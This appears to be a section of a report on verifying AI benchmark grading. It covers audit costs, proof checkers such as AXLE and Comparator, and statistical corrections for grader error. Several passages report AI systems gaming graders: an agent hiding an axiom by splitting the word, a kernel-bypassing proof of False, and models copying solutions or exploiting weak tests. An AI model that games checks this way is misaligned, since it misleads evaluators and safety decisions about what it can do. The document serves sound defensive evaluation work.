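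That trial used tasks people had designed. The closest evidence on machine-written tests comes from ProgramBench, in which an AI system rebuilds a program that it can run but not read. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, an agent wrote the original tests, each of which had to pass on the real program and fail on a dummy. Tu and colleagues audited 200 of these tasks with Codex and reported 114 likely faults, some of which the maintainers have confirmed. Nearly all concerned the environment or command-line options, and only one concerned whether a test was valid.

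The tests may be good, or Codex may have overlooked the same things as the agent that wrote them. The audit doesn't show which is true, because nobody planted faults to see whether Codex would find them. None of these studies compares how well a model audits tests from its own family and from others. An evaluator could measure this by having several models and some people plant faults in sound tests, then giving every auditor the same mix of sound and faulty tests.

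Human repairs aren't always an independent standard either. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how models reported possible faults in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and proposed repairs, and the maintainers released the repairs they accepted as version 2.1. Wang and colleagues say the maintainers developed the fixes used in the recall test without seeing the tool's findings. But if other models had helped find those faults, the test would leave out any that models tend to miss.

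### Auditors with a stake in the ranking

OpenAI's models compete on the benchmarks that OpenAI audited. The Decoder noted that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for retiring SWE-bench Verified, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. That wouldn't make the findings wrong, and parts of them have outside support. Claude, a competitor's model, flagged both of OpenAI's main examples from SWE-bench Verified without seeing OpenAI's account of them. OpenAI also had to retract its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped that benchmark, though its reason was that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

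The same conflict arises when a model audits a benchmark that ranks systems built on that model. Wang and colleagues used Claude as the auditor, and many of the highest-ranked systems on SWE-bench Verified run on Claude. Removing all flagged tasks moved one system based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet up eight places and one based on Claude 4 Sonnet down eight. Those two moves show no obvious favoritism, but they are far too few to rule it out. Aggarwal and Hu used Claude both to judge tests and to loosen them, so a misreading by Claude could affect both the flag and the regrading meant to confirm it.

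*TensorBench* (2026) uses both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to check every run for signs of cheating, and a rule determines which verdict is binding if the system under test uses the same model as one of the judges. When models audit the tests themselves, an evaluator can recalculate the ranking once for each developer's model, removing only the tasks that model flagged. If the rankings differ, people should review the tasks that caused the difference before anyone publishes a corrected score.

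## How much to check and what it costs

Replaying a proof takes machine time, auditing a test takes model time, and reading a formal statement takes the time of someone who knows the subject. These times grow with different things, so doubling the number of submissions does not double all three.

| Work | Done by | Grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding and replaying proofs | Computers | Length of the proofs and number of submissions |
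| Auditing tasks and their tests | AI models | Number of tasks, times the number of models |
| Auditing passing submissions | AI models | Number of submissions, or number of tasks if submissions share the new tests |
| Sorting what the audits report | People | Number of findings |
| Reading formal statements | Subject experts | Number of statements and of unfamiliar definitions behind them |

### Machine time for proofs

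A strict check of a typical AI-written proof takes a minute or two. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes the cloud service that includes Axiom Math's *verify proof* tool and compares the tool's speed with that of SafeVerify and Comparator. All three tools processed the same 1,000 requests, sampled at random from the service's ordinary traffic. Each request paired a formal statement with a candidate proof. The machine had 16 virtual processors and handled four requests at a time, allowing up to ten minutes for each.

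| Tool | Median time | Time for all 1,000 | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| verify proof | 0.97 seconds | 2.6 hours | 0 |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 seconds | 10.3 hours | 1 |
| Comparator | 95.7 seconds | 42.0 hours | 62 |

The two stricter tools are slower mainly because they reload the libraries for every request and pass the declarations through the kernel again. The verify proof tool skips both steps. It compares the statement with a trusted copy and rejects "sorry" and any axiom beyond the standard three, but it doesn't check that everything in Lean's memory got there through the kernel. Xin and colleagues show that a few lines of code can insert a "proof" of False with kernel checking switched off, and that verify proof accepts it.

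On the 1,000 ordinary requests, the other tools revealed no mistakes by the fast tool. It agreed with Comparator in all 938 cases where Comparator reached a verdict. However, 880 of those were rejections, so only the 58 proofs that both tools accepted are evidence about false accepts. SafeVerify rejected seven valid proofs because it could not match the internal names of private helper lemmas across two files.

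Xin and colleagues describe the service's users as cooperating clients, but an AI system under evaluation may not cooperate. They mention an AI coding agent that, in a submission to Math Inc's benchmark FormalQualBench, built the word "axiom" by joining "ax" and "iom". The word never appeared in the source, and the file compiled. verify proof catches this trick by checking the list of axioms, but an agent that hides an axiom might also find a way around the kernel.

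An evaluator can keep Comparator's protection and most of the fast tool's speed by running the fast tool on every request and Comparator only on those that pass. In this sample, at most 59 of the 1,000 requests passed the fast tool. If Comparator takes about as long on those as on the average request, the two stages need about 5 hours in total instead of 42. The two tools should run on separate machines, because the fast tool compiles the submission.

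Strict checking also costs little compared with finding the proofs. In OEIS Open, Adamczewski reports an average model cost of $6 to $10 per settled conjecture, so saving a minute or two of computer time per proof is a poor reason to accept a weaker check. Speed matters much more in training, where a single step can produce thousands of candidate proofs, but false accepts also matter much more there.

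Very long proofs can take hours to build. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that a clean build of the 13-million-line proof took 5 hours 52 minutes on 96 processor cores with 512 gigabytes of memory, or about 560 core-hours. This includes running every tactic but not the later replays by Comparator and nanoda. A replay alone can be much quicker. For example, nanoda checked the even longer Riemann proof in 28 minutes on 80 threads, or about 37 thread-hours, though on a different machine.

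Length is only a rough guide to how long a build takes. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the same theorem, compiled Anthropic's code. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the build took nearly twenty times as long as Mathlib's, although the code has only five or six times as many lines. About 11,700 of its files set their own limits on computation, some at 2,000 times Lean's default. A second build is still a small expense compared with the model output behind the proof, which The Next Web estimates would have cost about $300,000 at list prices.

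Upgrading an old proof can take more work than checking it. When Anthropic's proof moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 19% of its 29,511 proof files needed individual repair. Replaying a stored export after a kernel fix avoids these repairs.

### Model time for tests

Having a model read a task and its tests costs cents. Tu and colleagues ran BenchGuard on 50 bioinformatics tasks with five models for $14.38, or about 29 cents a task, in under 12 minutes. The table shows each model's cost and how many of the 24 issues from the experts' revisions it matched.

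| Model | Cost | Issues matched | Findings reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | $0.53 | 11 | 114 |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.92 | 12 | 102 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.31 | 9 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.64 | 8 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.98 | 13 | 66 |
| All five | $14.38 | 20 | 383 |

Price predicted quality poorly here. The cheapest model matched 11 issues for 53 cents, and the most expensive matched 13 for eleven times as much. Running all five is still worth the $14 cost, which is trivial for a benchmark that many developers will use.

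Reading the output is the larger burden. Tu and colleagues went through the 272 findings that matched no known issue in under an hour, or about 13 seconds each. That is enough time to sort findings into types, but not to run a grader or look at the data. A person who spent five minutes on each of the 383 findings would need about 32 hours.

Auditing a submission costs several dollars, because an agent has to build the project, study the code and write tests, and the total grows in proportion to the number of submissions. The saving that Yao and colleagues report implies that TestJack's full audit of 2,931 passing submissions on three benchmarks cost about $26,000, or $9 each.

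One of their variants needs fewer full audits because it reuses tests across all the submissions for a task. An agent first compares the task text with the official tests and writes tests for any requirements they miss. The program then picks a submission at random and gives it a full audit. If the audit produces a witness test, the program runs that test on every other submission for the task and removes those that fail. It does this up to three times per task, so DeepSWE's 113 tasks need at most 339 full audits instead of 2,848.

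The variant cost $4,037, 15.4% of the full price, and found 72.4% of the submissions the full audit refuted. The saving depends on having many submissions per task. The saving was 85% on DeepSWE but only 54% on SWE-Marathon, which had 28 passing submissions.

As the DeepSWE figures suggested, the 72.4% is little better than chance, because the variant refuted 63.6% of all submissions and a random selection of the same size would have found about as large a share. Only 49.2% of its refutations matched the full audit, partly because the reviewer judges each new test once, and a test based on a doubtful reading of the task then counts against dozens of submissions. The variant is a cheap way to collect tests for people to review, but an evaluator should not use its unreviewed verdicts to correct a score.

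Programming contests show the same difference in how costs grow. UOJ-Bench uses programs from the Universal Online Judge, a contest site. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) counts 479 faulty programs in it that the standard tests caught and 1,046 that passed those tests but failed on an input another user later found. Xie and colleagues cite UOJ-Bench's estimate that having a model attack submissions one by one would cost $100,000 a year. Their own agents write one set of inputs per problem, so checking each further program takes only the machine time to run it.

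### Expert time

The length of a proof has little effect on how much people need to read. The claim to be proved in the Fermat project was one line long, and the project also derives Mathlib's own version of the theorem from it, so nobody has to trust the definitions Claude introduced. Buzzard had an agent pick out every line of the repository that was neither a definition nor a proof, and he inspected the roughly 100 lines it returned.

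Fermat's Last Theorem is unusual because stating it requires only whole numbers and powers. Browning and colleagues spent ten months on the 50 statements in AnnalsChallenge, an average of five a month. That time includes writing the statements and adding missing definitions to Mathlib, so reviewing statements that someone else has written would take less. But the team also chose mostly easy cases. For the easiest grade, Mathlib already had every definition. The team formalized none of the 30 papers at the other extreme, where defining the terms for each paper would be a major research project.

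Some questions had to go to even scarcer experts, the people who wrote the original papers. For example, a paper may mention the "solution" of an equation without specifying which of several definitions it uses. Twelve of these authors answered the team's questions about their work.

Software tasks need less specialized readers, but often several for each task. OpenAI had five engineers review each of the 286 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that its filter had flagged, for a total of 1,430 reviews. Reviewing all 731 tasks this way would have taken 3,655 reviews. If a review takes an hour, the filter saved more than a year of one person's work.

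### How grader errors move a score

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how far grader errors could move the result. Let p be the share of submissions that are correct, a the share of wrong submissions that the grader passes, and b the share of correct submissions that it fails. The observed success rate is

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a,

and solving for p gives

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b).

Suppose a system scores 60% on a check that passes 20% of wrong submissions (a = 0.20) and fails 5% of correct ones (b = 0.05). Its true rate is 0.40/0.75, or about 53%. Out of 1,000 submissions, 533 are correct and 507 of those pass. Another 93 of the 467 wrong submissions also pass, for a total of 600 passes.

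The result is sensitive to a. If an evaluator knows only that a is between 15% and 25%, the true rate could be anywhere from 50% (if a is 25%) to 56% (if a is 15%).

It is also easy to put the wrong number into the formula. An audit of passing submissions measures the share of passes that are wrong, which in this example is 93/600, or 15.6%. The formula needs the share of wrong submissions that pass, which is 20%. With audit figures, another version is easier to use. If w is the share of passes that are wrong and v the share of failures that are correct, then

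p = q(1 − w) + (1 − q)v.

This formula gives TestJack's corrected success rate of 33.2% when q = 50.6%, w = 34.4% and v = 0. Yao and colleagues audited only passing submissions, so any false rejects would raise the corrected rate.

The correction fails when an evaluator applies one system's error rates to another. Suppose two systems both score 60%, and b is 5% for both, but a is 20% for the first and 40% for the second, which learned during training what such tests tend to overlook. Their true rates are 53% and 36%, but a shared correction would give them the same rate. An evaluator should therefore measure error rates on a sample of each system's own submissions, and do so again for each new model. A negative corrected rate is a clear sign that the error rates are wrong for that system. For example, a system that scores 15% cannot have a = 20%, even if earlier systems did.

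### What a clean sample can certify

Reviewers can rarely check every verdict, so they check a sample. Suppose they examine n verdicts chosen at random and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, and a Wilson interval gives a range for it. The interval contains every rate e that lies within z standard errors of the observed rate, where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With an observed rate of zero, the upper end is where

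e = z√(e(1 − e)/n), which gives e = z²/(n + z²).

Xie and colleagues checked a sample of 202 of their 906 findings and overturned none. The 95% Wilson upper bound on the error rate is 3.84/205.84, or 1.87%, so up to about 17 of the 906 could still be wrong.

| Verdicts checked, with no errors | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 202 | 1.87% |
| 381 | 1.0% |
| 3,838 | 0.1% |

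Each further reduction in the bound takes more work than the last, and a bound of 0.1% takes about ten times as much work as a bound of 1%. A single error among the 202 would have raised the bound to about 2.8%.

The formula assumes that every finding was equally likely to be in the sample. Xie and colleagues limited how many findings they sampled from any one problem and weighted the results to compensate, so the plain formula is only approximate for their study. This matters because errors cluster. One problem had produced 123 false findings earlier in the study, and the limit means that reviewers see few examples from a cluster like that. The bound also covers only errors that the reviewers would recognize.

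Reviewers can test the tasks that a filter doesn't flag in the same way. If OpenAI's engineers had reviewed a random 50 of the 445 tasks that their filter didn't flag and found nothing wrong, they could have concluded that at most about 32 of the 445 (7%) were broken.

None of this holds against a submitter who looks for the unchecked cases. Suppose an input validator makes a mistake on 1% of inputs. A random sample of 202 inputs has a 13% chance of missing the fault, and at worst the evaluator concludes that mistakes are rare. But a system that finds the fault can use it in every submission, which raises the error rate among its submissions to 100%. AXLE's fast tool has this problem. For ordinary requests, its 58 confirmed acceptances imply that less than about 6% of its acceptances are false, but it always accepts the proof of False that skips the kernel.

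If a leaderboard strictly checks only every twentieth proof, a submitter can put bad proofs in the other nineteen places, so an evaluator should draw the sample at random after all the submissions are in. A random 5% sample still misses a single bad proof 95% of the time, but it misses all of 60 bad proofs only about 5% of the time. Sampling can therefore protect a score that adds up hundreds of verdicts, but a claim that depends on one proof needs a full check of that proof.

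### An order of work

Machine checks should come first, then model audits, then human review, so that people don't spend hours on faults a program could have found in seconds. How much checking is needed depends on what the result is for.

| Step | Internal regression test | Public leaderboard | Safety decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the reference solution and the unsolved task through the grader, several times | Stop if the verdicts are right and the score has moved no more than it does between repeated runs | Continue once the verdicts are right | Continue once the verdicts are right |
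| Check accepted proofs strictly and rerun passing code in a clean environment | Do this only where a verdict changed, and stop if it explains the change | Continue once every pass has a repeatable verdict | Continue once every pass has a repeatable verdict |
| Have models from several developers audit the tasks, and rerun their evidence | Do this only for tasks still unexplained, then stop | Stop if the remaining disputed verdicts could not change the ranking | Continue once people have settled every disputed task |
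| Have people check a random sample of each system's passes and failures | Not needed | Stop when the possible error is smaller than the gap, or report a tie | Stop if the possible error cannot cross the threshold and no single verdict decides the matter |
| Have experts read every statement and examine every verdict that matters | Not needed | Do this for any result announced on its own, such as a solved open problem | Stop when two people have independently confirmed each verdict that could change the decision |

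A developer runs an internal regression test to see whether a new version of a system is worse than the old one. Many grader errors affect both versions alike and cancel out in the comparison. If 12 of 500 verdicts changed, the developer can check those 12 tasks first. The exception is a new version that has been trained further against the same tests, because its false accept rate may have risen.

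A leaderboard compares systems from different developers, and the grading errors in their scores may not cancel out. Suppose the leader scores 62% and the runner-up 60%. If reviewers check 202 of the leader's passes and find no errors, false accepts can account for at most 0.62 × 1.87%, or 1.2 points, which is less than the gap. If they check only 50 and find no errors, the limit is 4.4 points, so the order is undecided. Reviewers also need to sample the runner-up's failures, because false rejects may be lowering its score.

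For proof benchmarks, the organizers should move the experts' reading of the statements ahead of the system runs, because correcting a faulty statement later means repeating the runs. A model audit should still come before that reading, since it takes far less of the experts' time and can catch mistakes they miss, as it did for AnnalsChallenge.

OpenAI uses evaluation results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. For such decisions, the evaluator should put most of the effort into checking for errors that would make a dangerous system look safe. Suppose a company will release a model only if it can solve fewer than 20% of a set of hazardous tasks, and the grader reports 15%. False accepts would only make the model look more dangerous than it is. False rejects could mean the true rate is 20% or higher, if at least 5.9% of the reported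 failures were really successes. Checking 62 random failures and finding no successes would put the upper bound on that share below 5.9%.

If the grader had reported 19%, the same argument would need 308 checks that found no false rejects, because the true rate would reach the threshold if only 1.2% of the failures were false rejects. In a test of whether safeguards block harmful requests, a pass is the reassuring result, so the evaluator should sample the passes instead.
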